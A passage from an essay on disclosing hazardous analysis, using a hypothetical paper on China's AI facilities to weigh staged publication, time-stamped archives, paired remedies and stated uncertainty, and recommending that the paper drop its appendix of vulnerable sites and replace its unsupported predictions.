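Officials may also act on what they learn. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first kept quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, then confided in colleagues after war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered the British bomb project, though Weart traces official British research to the French paper of April 1939. The people who could repair the weaknesses in the invented paper are in Beijing, and American officials might regard a briefing there as helping an adversary. If the analyst briefs only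 Washington, officials there could use the appendix as a list of targets.

Staged publication means releasing an analysis in steps, for example to a few trusted readers first and to the public later. Its main advantage is that an author who withholds something can still publish it later, but can't take back what is already out. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months in 2019 to watch for misuse. Two master's students reproduced the model to show that withholding it was futile. Staging an argument is even harder, because the summary usually comes out first and can change expectations before anyone has seen the evidence.

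Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the pressure to publish first. An author deposits a time-stamped paper in a private archive and releases it when somebody else publishes a similar finding, or after a set period. Robert Hooke did something like this when he announced his law of springs as an anagram. The time stamp lets the author prove they had the finding first, though they may still have to share credit with whoever published first. It would also be hard to judge when two essays on Chinese strategy were similar enough to trigger release.

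Including a remedy can make a dangerous analysis useful. Wein and Manas Baveja found that terrorists with poor-quality prints could get past the fingerprint checks at American borders. They also showed that officials could largely solve the problem by taking prints from more fingers in such cases, and the government began adopting a version of their solution. But governments can ignore good advice. American investigators publicized weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials in 2003 and found the same weaknesses four years later.

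Of the options, stating uncertainty deals most directly with changed expectations. Readers easily overlook caveats, as the reception of *AI 2027* suggests, so the claim itself should include them. The analyst could write that there is no evidence yet that China has decided to speed up, and say what evidence would suggest that it has. This may disappoint an editor who wants a strong ending, but it gives Chinese readers less reason to think that Washington has made up its mind.

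### The revised paper

The analyst can publish the first chapter. Chinese engineers surely know that their project depends on a few facilities, and the argument may calm officials in Washington. The chapter would look less threatening if it discussed American facilities in equally general terms and recommended that both governments agree on how to tell each other about accidents.

The paper should omit the appendix, which gathers scattered facts into a form a saboteur could use. The conclusion that repairs would be slow is enough for the public argument. Two outside readers, including a China specialist, could check the estimates, and the paper could state that they did and that it leaves out the details.

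The closing pages would have passed the simple test because they reveal nothing, but they are probably the most harmful part of the draft. They predict Chinese behaviour without evidence and give American readers a reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what the analyst wanted. The analyst should replace them with an account of what nobody knows about Chinese intentions.

The analyst would have done better to consider all this before starting. Lewis et al. and Wasil et al. both advise researchers to look for hazards before doing the work. A colleague who saw the outline might have asked why the argument needed the names of the facilities, and the analyst might never have compiled the list of them.
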